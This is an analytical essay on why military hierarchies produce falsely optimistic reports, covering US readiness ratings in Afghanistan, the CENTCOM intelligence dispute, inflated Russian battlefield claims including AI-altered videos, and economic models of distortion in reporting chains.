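Young calls this a gimmick. The GAO suggested in July 2012 that the new title was partly responsible for the increase. It also noted that the requirement for personnel and equipment had dropped from 85 to 75 percent of a unit's authorized level, so a battalion with 80 of its 100 authorized trucks would have met the new standard but not the old one. The command replied that changing a title doesn't "equal a change in definition", according to a SIGAR report quoted by the blog emptywheel.

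SIGAR's 2014 audit gave the command some support on this. It compared all the versions and found that the standards for the overall rating had generally stayed the same. Some of the detailed thresholds fell, but others rose. Under one revision, for example, a police unit could stay at the third-highest level for training only if half its members had finished basic training, up from a third.

Young's timeline also doesn't show that anyone changed the label because of Andrews's question. But the change still made the answer misleading, because Andrews had asked about units that could fight on their own and the Pentagon's next figures were for units that still had advisers.

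### The units that nobody assessed

The number of top-rated army units then kept rising while the Americans and their allies withdrew the advisers who rated them. The table uses figures from SIGAR's 2014 audit, and the percentages are calculated from those figures.

| | January–April 2012 | April–July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| **Army units** | | |
| Independent with advisors | 20 | 93 |
| All units assessed | 200 | 195 |
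| Not assessed | 4 | 121 |
| Top-rated, as a share of those assessed | 10% | 48% |
| Top-rated, as a share of all units | 10% | 29% |
| **Police units** | | |
| Independent with advisors | 65 | 64 |
| All units assessed | 342 | 116 |
| Not assessed | 24 | 401 |
| Top-rated, as a share of those assessed | 19% | 55% |
| Top-rated, as a share of all units | 18% | 12% |

Although the number of top-rated police units had hardly changed, the figures could support claims of either progress or decline. The share of assessed police units with the top rating had almost tripled, but the share of all police units known to be at that level had fallen by a third.

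The army's improvement looks more substantial, because advisers assessed about as many units in 2013 as in 2012. But they may not have been the same units, and it is unclear whether any that dropped out of the assessments were stronger or weaker than the rest.

In July 2013 the command replaced the whole rating system. Its commanding general said the old one was inconsistent and not useful to leaders. The next set of ratings also fluctuated. The World (2016) reports that five of 18 regional police components were rated "fully capable" of training in April and only two in July, which may mean the method had changed again. The command then classified the ratings. By 2015 there was another scale, and the Afghan army hadn't reached its top level, "sustaining," in any category, according to The Intercept (2015).

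SIGAR later counted five changes of method during the American troop surge and the handover to Afghan forces, and concluded that these changes had made it impossible to track long-term progress. Young counts seven systems between 2010 and 2014. In 2020 the military also stopped publishing its data on enemy attacks. SIGAR called these data "one of the last remaining metrics" it had, according to an opinion article, *SIGAR* (2020).

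In the command's reply to the 2014 audit, Lieutenant General Mark Milley objected that the command based its assessment on other reports and commanders' own updates as well as the ratings. This is a fair point about how the generals formed their views, but the updates also came from officers on short tours, so they could easily have had the same bias.

### Lieutenant Colonel Davis

Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Davis spent a year travelling around Afghanistan from November 2010 for an Army office that supplied equipment to units in the field. His unclassified report, *Dereliction of Duty II* (2012), charged that senior officers had misrepresented conditions there so badly to Congress and the public that the truth had become "unrecognizable". He won a prize named after Ronald Ridenhour, whose letters exposed the My Lai massacre.

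Davis accused the military's leaders of omission and outright deception. PBS (2012) compared his accusation with Petraeus's March 2011 testimony that the Taliban's momentum had been "arrested in much of the country" and reversed in some important areas.

Davis's travels let him see clearly how official statements differed from what soldiers were seeing. But he didn't see a representative sample of the country, and Petraeus had claimed progress in only part of it. Davis also couldn't observe what the generals believed, so his evidence is much stronger on whether their statements were too hopeful than on whether they were lying.

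Lt. Colonel Davis accused the generals of misleading the public, which they could have done even if no one had misled them. In *The Surprising Lt. Colonel Davis*, Naím (2012) wrote that it was no surprise the war was going badly, but it was surprising that, according to Davis, it was going even worse.

### The Afghanistan Papers

The charge of deception returned in December 2019, when The Washington Post published documents it called the Afghanistan Papers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Washington Post's "Afghanistan Papers" and U.S. Policy*, most were notes and transcripts of interviews the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) held with more than 400 people between 2014 and 2018. The rest were about 190 short memos by Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary at the start of the war.

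Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who had advised American commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, made the most direct accusation. "Every data point was altered to present the best picture possible," he told the interviewers. He said surveys were totally unreliable but reinforced the belief that everything the Americans were doing was right. Sopko told the Post the documents showed that the American people had "constantly been lied to".

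A former White House official described how officials could present almost any figure as good news. They presented suicide bombings in Kabul as a sign that the Taliban were too weak to fight openly, and a rise in American deaths as proof that the troops were on the offensive. Either explanation might be right in a particular month, but if officials count both more and less violence as progress, nobody can use the level of violence to judge how the war is going.

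SIGAR conducted the interviews to draw lessons for future wars and didn't design them to measure how often officials lied. It didn't choose interviewees at random, and many were looking back on a war that had gone badly. Crowley's statement is serious evidence because he worked with the commanders, but "every data point" is hard to take literally. The ratings in the table above, for instance, show a fall in the number of top-rated police units.

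SIGAR objected to the Post's description of the papers as a secret history. It had written about the same problems for years, in seven studies of lessons from the war and more than 300 audits and other publications. In 2016, for example, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported SIGAR's findings that insurgents controlled or influenced 33 of Afghanistan's 407 districts, that another 116 were contested, and that the Americans couldn't see how well most Afghan units were trained.

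The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) argued that many interviewees had already said the same things in public. One of them, an Afghan named Miakhel, told SIGAR that government troops outnumbered the Taliban six to one in one area but were selling their weapons and fuel. He had published the story in *Foreign Policy* four years earlier. WBUR (2019) quoted a former American ambassador to Afghanistan as saying he didn't think he had "gilded many lilies" in his public comments or his interviews.

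These replies are persuasive against a single coordinated deception. They don't rebut Crowley, because a headquarters can alter its figures even while an independent watchdog is publishing bad news. Nor does the fact that a determined reader could find the truth in an audit mean that generals told it to Congress.

### The dispute over intelligence on Islamic State

U.S. Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. After Islamic State swept through northern Iraq in 2014, some of the command's intelligence analysts complained that their superiors were changing or suppressing reports to make the campaign against the group look more successful.

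In 2016 a Joint Task Force of House Republicans concluded that management changes since mid-2014 had led the command to issue intelligence inconsistent with the judgments of many senior career analysts. In January 2017 the Pentagon's inspector general reported finding no "systematic or intentional distortion" and no misconduct, according to The Washington Times (2017).

The inspector general found that the command's reports on Iraqi forces' progress against Islamic State were "generally more positive" than the analysts' own assessments, but considered them neither false nor outside reasonable bounds, according to BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report*. About half of the 82 analysts whom investigators interviewed believed that someone had distorted the intelligence, the International Business Times reported.

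One disputed edit to a report on an Islamic State attack on the Al Asad air base changed the description of the attack from successful to unsuccessful. That could be spin or an ordinary disagreement. If a few attackers get inside a base and die there without doing much damage, two honest analysts might describe the result differently.

The inspector general attributed some of the disagreements to routine debate and the rush of a new war. The inspector general also criticised the command's managers for poor communication, too little feedback and unclear policies, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. General Joseph Votel, who by then led Central Command, said he was acting on the recommendations. The chairmen of the House committees said the analysts' perception of distortion was "understandable and widespread", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel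 Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017).

The two investigations disagreed mainly about why the reports were so positive. Senior officers are entitled to overrule an analyst, and the inspector general's finding should count heavily against the charge that they did so dishonestly. But haste and poor communication would normally produce mistakes in both directions, so they don't explain why the reports were on the whole more positive than the analysts. The leaders may have been more confident in the Iraqi forces than their analysts were, or they may have known what kind of news their superiors wanted.

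### Deceit, self-deception and pressure

SIGAR again interviewed former senior officials for its final report, published in December 2025, shortly before the agency closed. William Wood, the ambassador in Kabul from 2007 to 2009, said that even in his early days he had a sense that "we were kidding ourselves". Michael McKinley, the ambassador from 2014 to 2016, said that officials had discussed a possible collapse of the Afghan government five years before it happened, although only a minority expected one.

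If officials were raising these doubts inside the government, their superiors may have been better informed than the public. But all these interviews took place after the collapse, so hindsight may have affected what people remembered.

Other officials seem to have been sincerely optimistic. Even after the Taliban had won, Hugo Llorens, who led the American embassy in Kabul after McKinley, told SIGAR that "we were on the winning end" and that the United States should have stayed. He had nothing obvious to gain by saying so. On 9 August 2021, six days before the government fell, the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, said he had "the proof" that Afghanistan had more than 300,000 soldiers and police. Kirby may well have believed the figure, but SIGAR had been warning about ghost soldiers for years.

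Pressure from above is better documented than organised lying. Young draws on more than 1,200 interviews by SIGAR's staff to describe how Congress and the White House demanded quick progress from senior officials. Those officials passed the demand down until it reached the trainers working with Afghan units. The trainers were new to the job and couldn't make the units improve faster, but they could affect how the military measured improvement. Young thinks many of the Americans involved were sincerely devoted to building Afghan institutions. Even an honest leader, he writes, can leave subordinates with the impression that looking successful matters more than succeeding.

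Young's account fits the repeated changes to the rating scale, but it doesn't show how many trainers knowingly inflated grades. The best test would be to compare what advisers wrote about each Afghan unit with the grade that reached Congress, but the individual assessments were classified when SIGAR audited the ratings in 2014.

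## The Russian army: hollow units in 2022 and false advances since

Much of the evidence about American progress reports in Afghanistan came from a public watchdog. The Russian army has no equivalent, so outsiders have to judge its reporting from events on the battlefield, leaks and the complaints of Russian bloggers who support the war.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 but failed to take Kyiv, and by early April it had withdrawn from northern Ukraine. Many of its units were much weaker than they had looked. False reports probably hid some of that weakness from Russia's leaders, but this is harder to prove than the weakness itself, because Russia doesn't publish its units' readiness reports.

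### Brigades without enough soldiers

In August 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that Russia had 168 battalion tactical groups, battalions reinforced with tanks and artillery. Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, two specialists on the Russian military, explained in War on the Rocks in June 2022 why the army was weaker than its list of units suggested. The army had kept more brigades and vehicles than its peacetime soldiers could fill. A brigade designed for 3,500 soldiers might have 2,500, of whom about 30 percent would be conscripts. The army wasn't supposed to send conscripts to war, so it could deploy only about 1,700 of the brigade's soldiers. Infantry were especially scarce, so armoured vehicles drove into Ukraine with a crew but few soldiers in the back.

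Units could be hollow without anyone lying, because the general staff had chosen that design and expected to call up reservists for a big war. President Vladimir Putin didn't call them up until September. Commanders may also have padded their rolls, and Putin may not have understood how little infantry he had, but both are inferences.

The deployment of conscripts provides better evidence of a false report. On 8 March 2022 Putin said no conscripts were fighting in Ukraine. The next day the defence ministry admitted that some were, and his spokesman said Putin had ordered prosecutors to investigate the officials responsible. In June a military prosecutor put the number of conscripts at about 600 and said the army had punished about a dozen officers. Either somebody had misinformed Putin, or he had lied and then blamed his subordinates.

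### Banners over ruined barracks

In December 2022, The New York Times published one of the most detailed accounts of corruption in the Russian army. Sergei Khrabrykh, a former army captain, said that a deputy defence minister had telephoned him in a panic in 2016 because a delegation was about to visit the base of the Kantemirovskaya Tank Division, near Moscow, where most of the money for rebuilding had disappeared and little work had been done. Khrabrykh said he put up cheap facades and hung banners over the worst of the decay, and that guides kept the visitors away from the rest. This is one man's account, but it describes hiding the state of a base from visitors, much as a false readiness report would.

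The division later suffered heavy losses in northeastern Ukraine. In March 2022 Ukrainian military intelligence said that when one of the division's regiments took tanks out of storage, only one in ten worked, because thieves had stripped the rest. Ukraine had a motive to spread such a story. Photographs of abandoned Russian trucks with split tyres are firmer evidence of bad maintenance, though they can't show whether anyone had certified the trucks as being in good order.

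There is certainly corruption in the defence ministry. In July 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Timur Ivanov, a former deputy minister, to 13 years in prison for embezzlement. His case concerned bank transfers and the purchase of ferries, so it isn't evidence of how many tanks didn't work.

Training is even harder to check. Russia said that 200,000 people took part in its Zapad exercise in September 2021, but Western analysts doubted that figure. Even an accurate figure would have measured only attendance, and a large, scripted exercise is a poor test of how a battalion will perform when its plan fails.

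### A plan for ten days

The political forecast was also wrong. In a November 2022 study published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues found that Russia had planned to complete the invasion in ten days. To keep the plan secret, planners told so few people that many units learned they were going to war only hours beforehand.

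In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had led the Kremlin to expect Ukraine's government to fall quickly. The FSB had also commissioned polls which showed that many Ukrainians were ready to resist, but it is unclear whether Putin saw them. In March 2022 the White House said that Putin felt misled by his military and that his advisers were too afraid to tell him the truth. It didn't publish the intelligence behind this claim, and the Kremlin rejected the claim.

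The forecast of little resistance probably did the most damage. Units that believed it drove towards Kyiv in long columns with too few supplies, and even brigades at full strength would have suffered on those roads. The shortage of infantry was a deliberate gamble that might have worked in a ten-day war. Corruption weakened the army, though nobody has measured by how much. False readiness reports would help explain why its leaders thought it could carry out the plan.

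### Siversk, 2024

The evidence of false reporting is much stronger for the years since 2022, when reports often concerned whether Russian troops held a particular village. Russian military bloggers have long complained about these "beautiful reports". Some raise money for army units, and others have ties to the Kremlin.

In November 2024, several of them wrote that Russia had removed Colonel General Gennady Anashkin, who commanded its southern group of forces, over false reports of advances near Siversk, a town in the Donetsk region. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch Nov 22-25 2024* (2024) relays a claim that his superiors found out only because someone senior visited unexpectedly. According to a Telegram post cited in SOFX's *Russian commander dismissed amid allegations of false battlefield reports in Ukraine*, the army had invited reporters to interview soldiers about victories in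 villages it hadn't captured.

Bloggers also claimed that the authorities had arrested the commander of the 3rd Combined Arms Army, his chief of staff and a brigade commander, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2024* (2024). The popular channel Rybar complained that the system had taken two months to react, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia removes commander in Ukraine for misleading reports, war bloggers say* (2024).

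The Russian government didn't confirm any of this at the time. Sources in the defence ministry told the Russian outlet RBC that Anashkin's departure was a planned rotation, according to CNN (2024). The ministry might well have described it that way whether or not it had just discovered such a deception.

### Kupyansk, 2025

If the removals were a warning to other commanders, the effect didn't last. In October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, claimed that his troops had surrounded 18 Ukrainian battalions at Kupyansk, a town in the Kharkiv region. One blogger wrote that Gerasimov had again announced a success before it happened, but that reality would "soon catch up with his reports", according to Charter97 (2025). In November Russian leaders announced that their troops had taken the town.

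On 12 December 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself on the outskirts of Kupyansk. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 19, 2025* (2025) reports that a week later Putin repeated his claim that the town had fallen weeks earlier. He suggested that the footage was fake, arguing that drones made the town impossible to approach. By then Ukrainian troops had retaken much of Kupyansk. A Ukrainian spokesman said that the Russians still inside were surrounded, had no food and were running out of ammunition.

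On 24 December a blogger with links to the Kremlin published a corrected map showing that Russian troops had held three settlements north and northwest of Kupyansk before the Ukrainian counterattack, whereas officials had claimed 11, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025). The following May, Gerasimov was claiming advances *west* of the town. By September 2026 Russian forces had reportedly postponed taking it until spring 2027.

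### Measuring the gap

On 27 January 2026 Gerasimov said that Russian forces had seized 17 settlements and more than 500 square kilometres since the start of the month. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), a think tank in Washington, found evidence of Russian gains in only 265.45 square kilometres, even counting places that soldiers had infiltrated but not captured. Most of the settlements Gerasimov listed covered less than two square kilometres, so seizing many of them could still amount to a very small advance.

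The Institute for the Study of War has made the same comparison for other periods. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 18, 2025* (2025) gives figures for 2025, and a September assessment from the institute (2026) gives those for August.

| Period and area | Claimed (sq km) | Observed (sq km) | Claimed ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole front | 6,300 (Gerasimov) | about 4,700 | 1.3 |
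| 1–27 January 2026, whole front | over 500 (Gerasimov) | 265 | 1.9 |
| August 2026, Donetsk region | 270 (Putin) | 104 | 2.6 |

The August figure of 104 includes infiltration. The institute estimates that Russian forces seized only 73 square kilometres, which would make Putin's claim 3.7 times too high. The rows cover different areas and claimants, so the ratios don't prove that exaggeration is getting worse. But an increase would make sense, because officers still had deadlines to meet while the area that Russia seized or consolidated across the whole front fell, by the institute's estimates, from 506 square kilometres in August 2025 to 90 in August 2026.

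The institute uses only public sources, including commercial satellite images and soldiers' videos. Its analysts match buildings and roads in a video to a map to work out who was where. They miss any village that Russian soldiers captured without leaving public evidence, and they have admitted that their method underestimated Ukrainian gains near Lyman. The institute isn't neutral. It argues that giving up land Russia can't easily take would be a strategic mistake for Ukraine, and it calls the Russian claims lies.

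Its figures are therefore estimates, but missing evidence is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Russian units like to publish videos of captured villages and pro-war bloggers also disputed Gerasimov's claims. One joked in January that there might be a "hidden side of Kupyansk" where all the seizures and encirclements were happening.

Some claims were also easy to test. On 1 September 2026 Putin said his troops had taken Svyatohirsk, north of Slovyansk. Six days later a Ukrainian general, Andriy Biletskyi, published a video of himself talking calmly in the town. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), Russian soldiers had come no closer than about 13 kilometres to the town in that year's offensive.

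### What a false map does to soldiers

An inflated report often starts with a real event, such as a few soldiers entering a village and leaving again. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026) summarises a prominent blogger's complaint from November 2026 that officers routinely passed off such raids as the capture of whole settlements, because inflated successes won promotions. He wrote that the exaggeration grew as reports moved up the chain. If four headquarters in turn each added only 20 percent, a gain of 100 square kilometres would reach Moscow as 207.

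The bloggers say the resulting map hurts the army in several ways. At Kupyansk, commanders who thought the town was secure moved their reserves elsewhere too early, which left gaps for Ukrainian troops to enter. Soldiers still fighting there lost their combat pay because the battle was officially over.

Troops also lose fire support. According to a blogger with Kremlin ties, Russian forces can't call for strikes on places they claim to hold. A company may thus have to attack a Ukrainian-held village without artillery because headquarters has marked it as captured. Neighbouring units may plan attacks in the mistaken belief that their flank is guarded.

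A commander who has falsely reported a village as taken can admit the lie or send soldiers to take the village before anyone checks, which is the most harmful way to correct the report. The false claims near Siversk in 2024 reportedly led to assaults around Bilohorivka and, according to bloggers, to "unjustified losses" (The Moscow Times, 2024). *«Красиві звіти» коштують росіянам території* (Skuratov, 2026) cites a blogger who described the same thing near Lyman in September 2026, saying that commanders were hurriedly forming assault groups from untrained men to recover positions before the scale of the losses became clear.

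Admitting a lack of progress is risky too. A blogger reported that in December 2025 the army replaced the commander of the 272nd Motorized Rifle Regiment because he had made no progress toward taking two villages near Kupyansk. His successor had until 1 January to take them, although the regiment was short of soldiers and drones.

The bloggers can't prove that the reports caused all of these losses. They have favourite units and commanders, and blaming a defeat on lying officers is safer than blaming it on the president. But bloggers with different loyalties tell similar stories, and the Ukrainian advances at Kupyansk and Lyman confirm that Russia's hold on these areas was weaker than it had claimed.

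### Flags that nobody raised

By September 2025, Russian units were sending soldiers into villages they didn't control just to wave a flag at a drone, and some of those soldiers presumably died doing it. The units were exploiting the use of video, which was supposed to make false reports harder. When a soldier films a flag on a roof, headquarters has something to check and analysts can locate the roof.

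In June 2026 Russian forces found a way to make videos of their soldiers with a flag in a village without sending any soldiers there. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes the likely method. Somebody films the real village, probably by drone, and an AI video model adds the soldiers and the flag. Quick cuts and sudden zooms keep the soldiers on screen too briefly for most viewers to notice mistakes. Because the village is real, the usual check of matching the buildings to a map confirms the location.

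The mistakes in these videos can be obvious. One video showed a soldier of impossible proportions who suddenly vanished, and in another a flag melted into a roof. The institute counted at least 35 suspect videos between June and August, and detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered, with high confidence. The software misses some alterations that a trained person can see, so the true number of altered videos may be higher. The practice continued into the autumn. Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, reports a suspect clip of an artillery strike in Druzhkivka that a blogger posted on 15 November.

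The videos seem to come from particular units and bloggers rather than a central programme. Several credited the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade with taking seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the front line. According to a Ukrainian military observer, the brigade's superiors had already investigated it that spring and found that it had exaggerated the ground it held. Ukrainian military sources told BBC News Ukraine that real infiltration is still the main tactic, and that units turn to AI when they can't get even a small group into a village.

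Some commanders have reportedly lost their jobs over false reports. In July 2026 the commander of Russia's northern group of forces dismissed the head of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of his battalion commanders after the regiment published altered footage from Bilyi Kolodyaz, according to a source that covers the group. On 5 December Rob Lee said the army had recently removed another regiment commander, near Dobropillia, for presenting AI-altered videos as proof of false advances, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). Russia hasn't confirmed the removal, and it is unclear whether this is the start of a crackdown or an isolated case.

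It is also unclear how many of the videos were meant for superiors. Some units may have wanted to show that they had met a deadline, while others may only have wanted to impress the public.

### Is Putin deceived, or deceiving?

Two unnamed officials told the Financial Times in December 2025 that Putin's military and security briefings inflated Ukrainian casualties, stressed Russia's advantages and played down its failures. The Institute for the Study of War found this account consistent with what it had observed in public (*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025*, 2025). Putin's deadlines for capturing the whole Donetsk region are also consistent with the officials' account. By September 2026 he had set at least 15, and his army had missed them all.

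Putin also has reasons to exaggerate, regardless of what he believes. He wants Ukraine to hand over land that his army hasn't taken, and the offer looks better if the army seems about to take it anyway. On 4 July 2026 he told President Donald Trump by telephone that Russia had captured the city of Kostyantynivka, but it still hadn't fully captured the city two months later. Russian officials used similar claims at peace talks in Abu Dhabi in November. In December 2025 the defence minister, then Gerasimov and then Putin spoke about the war on three successive days, and each made bigger claims than the one before, so that Putin went beyond even his generals' inflated account.

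He also says he doesn't rely on the generals alone. In September he listed Gerasimov and almost all the intelligence agencies involved in the war as his sources and called his picture of the battlefield "quite objective". If that is true, he should have heard that his troops weren't in Svyatohirsk; otherwise, his confidence is a sign of how badly informed he is.

The army's decisions are better evidence than speeches, because acting on a false map harms the army. Commanders who knew Kupyansk was still in dispute would have had little reason to move their reserves away. Moving them suggests that somebody with authority over those reserves believed the reports, or was unwilling to act as if they were false. Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 16, 2026* (2026) suggests that the high command may be unaware of the real situation or unwilling to admit it "even to itself".

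Most likely, Putin is misinformed about a good deal and also knowingly exaggerates. By 19 December he was dismissing video evidence of the trouble at Kupyansk, so it is hard to believe he knew nothing of it. But nobody outside his circle knows what he thinks of his briefings, and the claim that they mislead him rests heavily on two anonymous officials.

Kostyantynivka shows how the two kinds of falsehood can support each other. Russian commanders had already reported the city's capture to their superiors in June 2026, according to a Ukrainian general quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia turns to AI videos to fake battlefield success near Kostiantynivka*. Putin announced the capture on 3 July. In September a channel linked to the 3rd Combined Arms Army published a video of a strike on a Ukrainian position inside Kostyantynivka, but gave the location as a settlement beyond the city. The channel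 probably gave a false location because the true one would have contradicted the president.

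## Why hierarchies produce false reports

A Russian officer who claims a village he hasn't taken and an American captain who makes up counseling dates both have a superior who wants good news. Economists and other researchers have proposed several reasons why people in such different organisations mislead their superiors. Most of these researchers had companies and government offices in mind. Armies are a useful test of their theories because, in war, other evidence often shows later what the reports got wrong.

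### Small changes at every level

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the American foreign service, compared bureaucracy to the game in which players whisper a sentence down a line. According to Econlib, he thought error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain.

Suppose a company reports 100 enemy dead and five headquarters in turn each improve the figure by 10 percent. It becomes 110, then 121, 133, 146 and finally 161. After n levels, a true figure T that grows by a share g at each level reaches:

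Report = T × (1 + g)ⁿ

The final report is 61 percent too high, although nobody changed the number they received by more than a tenth.

Omissions compound too, and much faster. If a patrol knows 64 useful facts and each of six levels passes on half of what it receives, one fact, or 1.6 percent of the total, reaches the top.

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same arithmetic in 1967 to explain why companies can't grow forever. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out his formula. If each subordinate carries out a share a of what the superior intends, an organisation with n levels carries out only aⁿ⁻¹ of what its head intends. Williamson blamed this shortfall on losses in both the reports going up and the orders coming down.

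Having fewer levels of command helps only if each level still passes on intentions reliably enough. An army of 15,625 soldiers needs six levels of commanders if each commander supervises five people, but only three if each supervises 25. If a, the share of intentions preserved at each level, is 0.9, the tall army keeps 53 percent of its commander's intentions and the flat one keeps 73 percent. But a commander with 25 subordinates has less time for each of them. If that lowers a below 0.81, the flat army keeps less than the tall army's 53 percent.

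Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell stories and copy drawings, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 copies. The participants often thought they had left out nothing important. The experiments are limited evidence about armies, since a typed number doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Forgetting also doesn't explain why the mistakes in military reports so often make the reporter look good.

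Anthony Downs, another economist, proposed self-interest as a motive. He assumed that officials act on it at least part of the time, some seeking promotion and others a quiet life. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) concluded that distortions often accumulate from level to level instead of being corrected, so leaders may receive reports that are too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. The paper, a short summary of a much longer book, presents these ideas as hypotheses and gives no data.

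Two other economists, Marris and Mueller, argued that errors add up along the chain instead of multiplying, which would make the final figure in the example above 50 percent too high instead of 61. They also thought that effective monitoring could contain the errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the claim about monitoring because a copy can't be more faithful than the original. Their objection holds when a headquarters has only the report, but a headquarters with its own photographs can correct the report's errors, as David Bensusan-Butt did with the RAF's bombing claims.

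If false reports come mainly from distortions that compound up the chain, the same event should look better at each successive headquarters. A Russian blogger described this pattern, but the better-documented cases are mixed. When nine pilots claimed credit for shooting down one Dornier in 1940, all the excess came from the pilots, and the group headquarters just recorded their claims. At My Lai, the official total included Company C's count of 84 enemy dead unchanged. But the reported number of civilian dead shrank on the way up, from Captain Medina's figure of 20–28 to none in the division's reports to higher headquarters. Omissions seem to compound more reliably than inflation, perhaps because leaving out a line is easier to excuse than changing a number.

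### What a biased reporter can still convey

A commander who expects exaggeration can try to correct for it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a listener can learn from someone with a known bias.

Suppose a brigade has 1,000 soldiers in reserve, and one of its battalions needs some number of them between 0 and 1,000, with every number equally likely. The brigade commander wants to send exactly what the battalion needs. The battalion commander knows the need but always wants 100 more. If the brigade granted every request in full, a battalion that needed 300 soldiers would ask for 400. If the brigade then subtracted 100 from each request, the battalion would ask for 500, and the brigade would soon be unable to infer the need from the exact number requested.

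A vaguer message can survive. Let the battalion say only that its need is "low" or "high", with a cutoff c between them. The brigade responds to each message by sending the middle of that range. For the system to hold together, a battalion whose need is exactly at the cutoff must have no preference between the two answers. Writing b for the bias, and measuring everything as a share of the reserve:

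c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, a commander wants 100 more soldiers than the battalion needs, and the cutoff is 0.3, or 300 soldiers. A report of "low" brings 150 soldiers and a report of "high" brings 650. If the battalion needs 300, its commander wants 400, which is halfway between the two, so either report suits him equally well. If it needs 290, he wants 390, which is closer to 150, so he truthfully reports "low". The cutoff is below the middle to make "high" less tempting, because a commander who exaggerates a modest need will get far more soldiers than even he wants.

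| Extra soldiers the battalion wants | The most it can convey |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact number |
| 50 | Whether the need is 0–133, 133–467 or 467–1,000 |
| 100 | Whether the need is 0–300 or 300–1,000 |
| 250 or more | Nothing |

At a bias of 250, the cutoff falls to zero. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture compares this to a job applicant saying "I'm a good worker", which every applicant would say. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

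The brigade commander in this model loses detail but isn't fooled, because he knows the bias and allows for it. The same was true of the Pentagon staff officers who knew their compliance figures were unreliable, and of the German army staff, which halved its troops' claims of destroyed tanks. But the Japanese high command was fooled in October 1944, when it believed false reports of a victory and moved its decisive battle to Leyte.

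Crawford and Sobel also assume that nothing deters people from lying, whereas an officer may risk a court-martial or simply dislike doing it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper, adds such a deterrent and finds that biased people then almost always overstate, with many of them sending the highest possible message. This is close to what happened with mandatory training in the US Army, where companies with time for 86 percent of it reported 100, so a reader can't tell them from companies that did everything. Ethical fading would lead more people to report the maximum by weakening the deterrent to lying.

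An inflated figure can be harmless to a staff officer who discounts it but mislead a member of Congress who believes it.

### Telling the general what the general thinks

Subordinates don't always exaggerate in the same direction. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why they may shade their reports toward whatever the boss already believes.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model plainly. A boss pays an employee to estimate some quantity. The estimate improves with effort, but the boss can't see the effort and may never learn the true answer. The boss does have a rough estimate of his own, so he rewards the employee for coming close to it.

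Suppose a general thinks there are 500 guerrillas in a province, and an intelligence officer finds evidence of 900. If the officer knows the general's figure, his safest report is 500, and the general learns nothing. If the officer has only heard hints, he might guess that the general's figure is around 700 and report that. A general who gives the report and his own estimate equal weight will settle on 600, when an honest report would have led him to 700. He will also be too confident in his estimate, because he doesn't know that the report was partly based on his own opinion.

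In this model, the general judges the officer's report against his own estimate because he has no other way to identify and reward careful work, not because he is vain. If he stopped rewarding the officer, the officer would report more honestly but have less reason to investigate. Prendergast shows that a firm may sensibly accept less investigation and give up incentive pay.

Unlike the others, this theory predicts that a pessimistic boss will get pessimistic reports. It fits the dispute over enemy strength in 1967, when the American headquarters in Saigon wanted to believe that enemy forces were shrinking and produced estimates that supported this belief. But General Davidson had told his officers outright what headquarters would accept, so obedience explains the result at least as well.

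The theory poorly explains the advisers' ratings in Afghanistan. They tended to drop when a new team arrived, even though there is no reason to think the generals became pessimistic each time.

Nyman and Cummins, in *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, found that competition for promotion can also turn employees into yes-men, particularly when the boss holds a strong opinion and little information arrives later to test it. Estimates of guerrilla strength meet both conditions, but a claim to have captured a village is easier to disprove because enemy soldiers may film themselves there. Russian officers kept making such claims anyway, which suggests they had a stronger motive than agreeing with the boss.

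### Effort moves to what is counted

The theories above explain what a subordinate will say about a given set of facts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, instead analyze how a reward changes the work itself when an employee has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. In their main example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, writing and speech.

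Their model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. Rewarding one task increases the total work they do but shifts their time toward that task.

A hypothetical infantry company spends 80 hours a week outside its base, either hunting guerrillas or talking to villagers. In this example, the value of a week's work is the hours spent hunting multiplied by the hours spent talking, since soldiers who know nothing about a village can't tell whom to look for. On a fixed salary, the company splits its time evenly, and the value is 40 × 40 = 1,600. When its commander offers leave for killing guerrillas, the company goes out for 100 hours instead of 80 and spends all of them hunting, so the value falls to 100 × 0 = 0.

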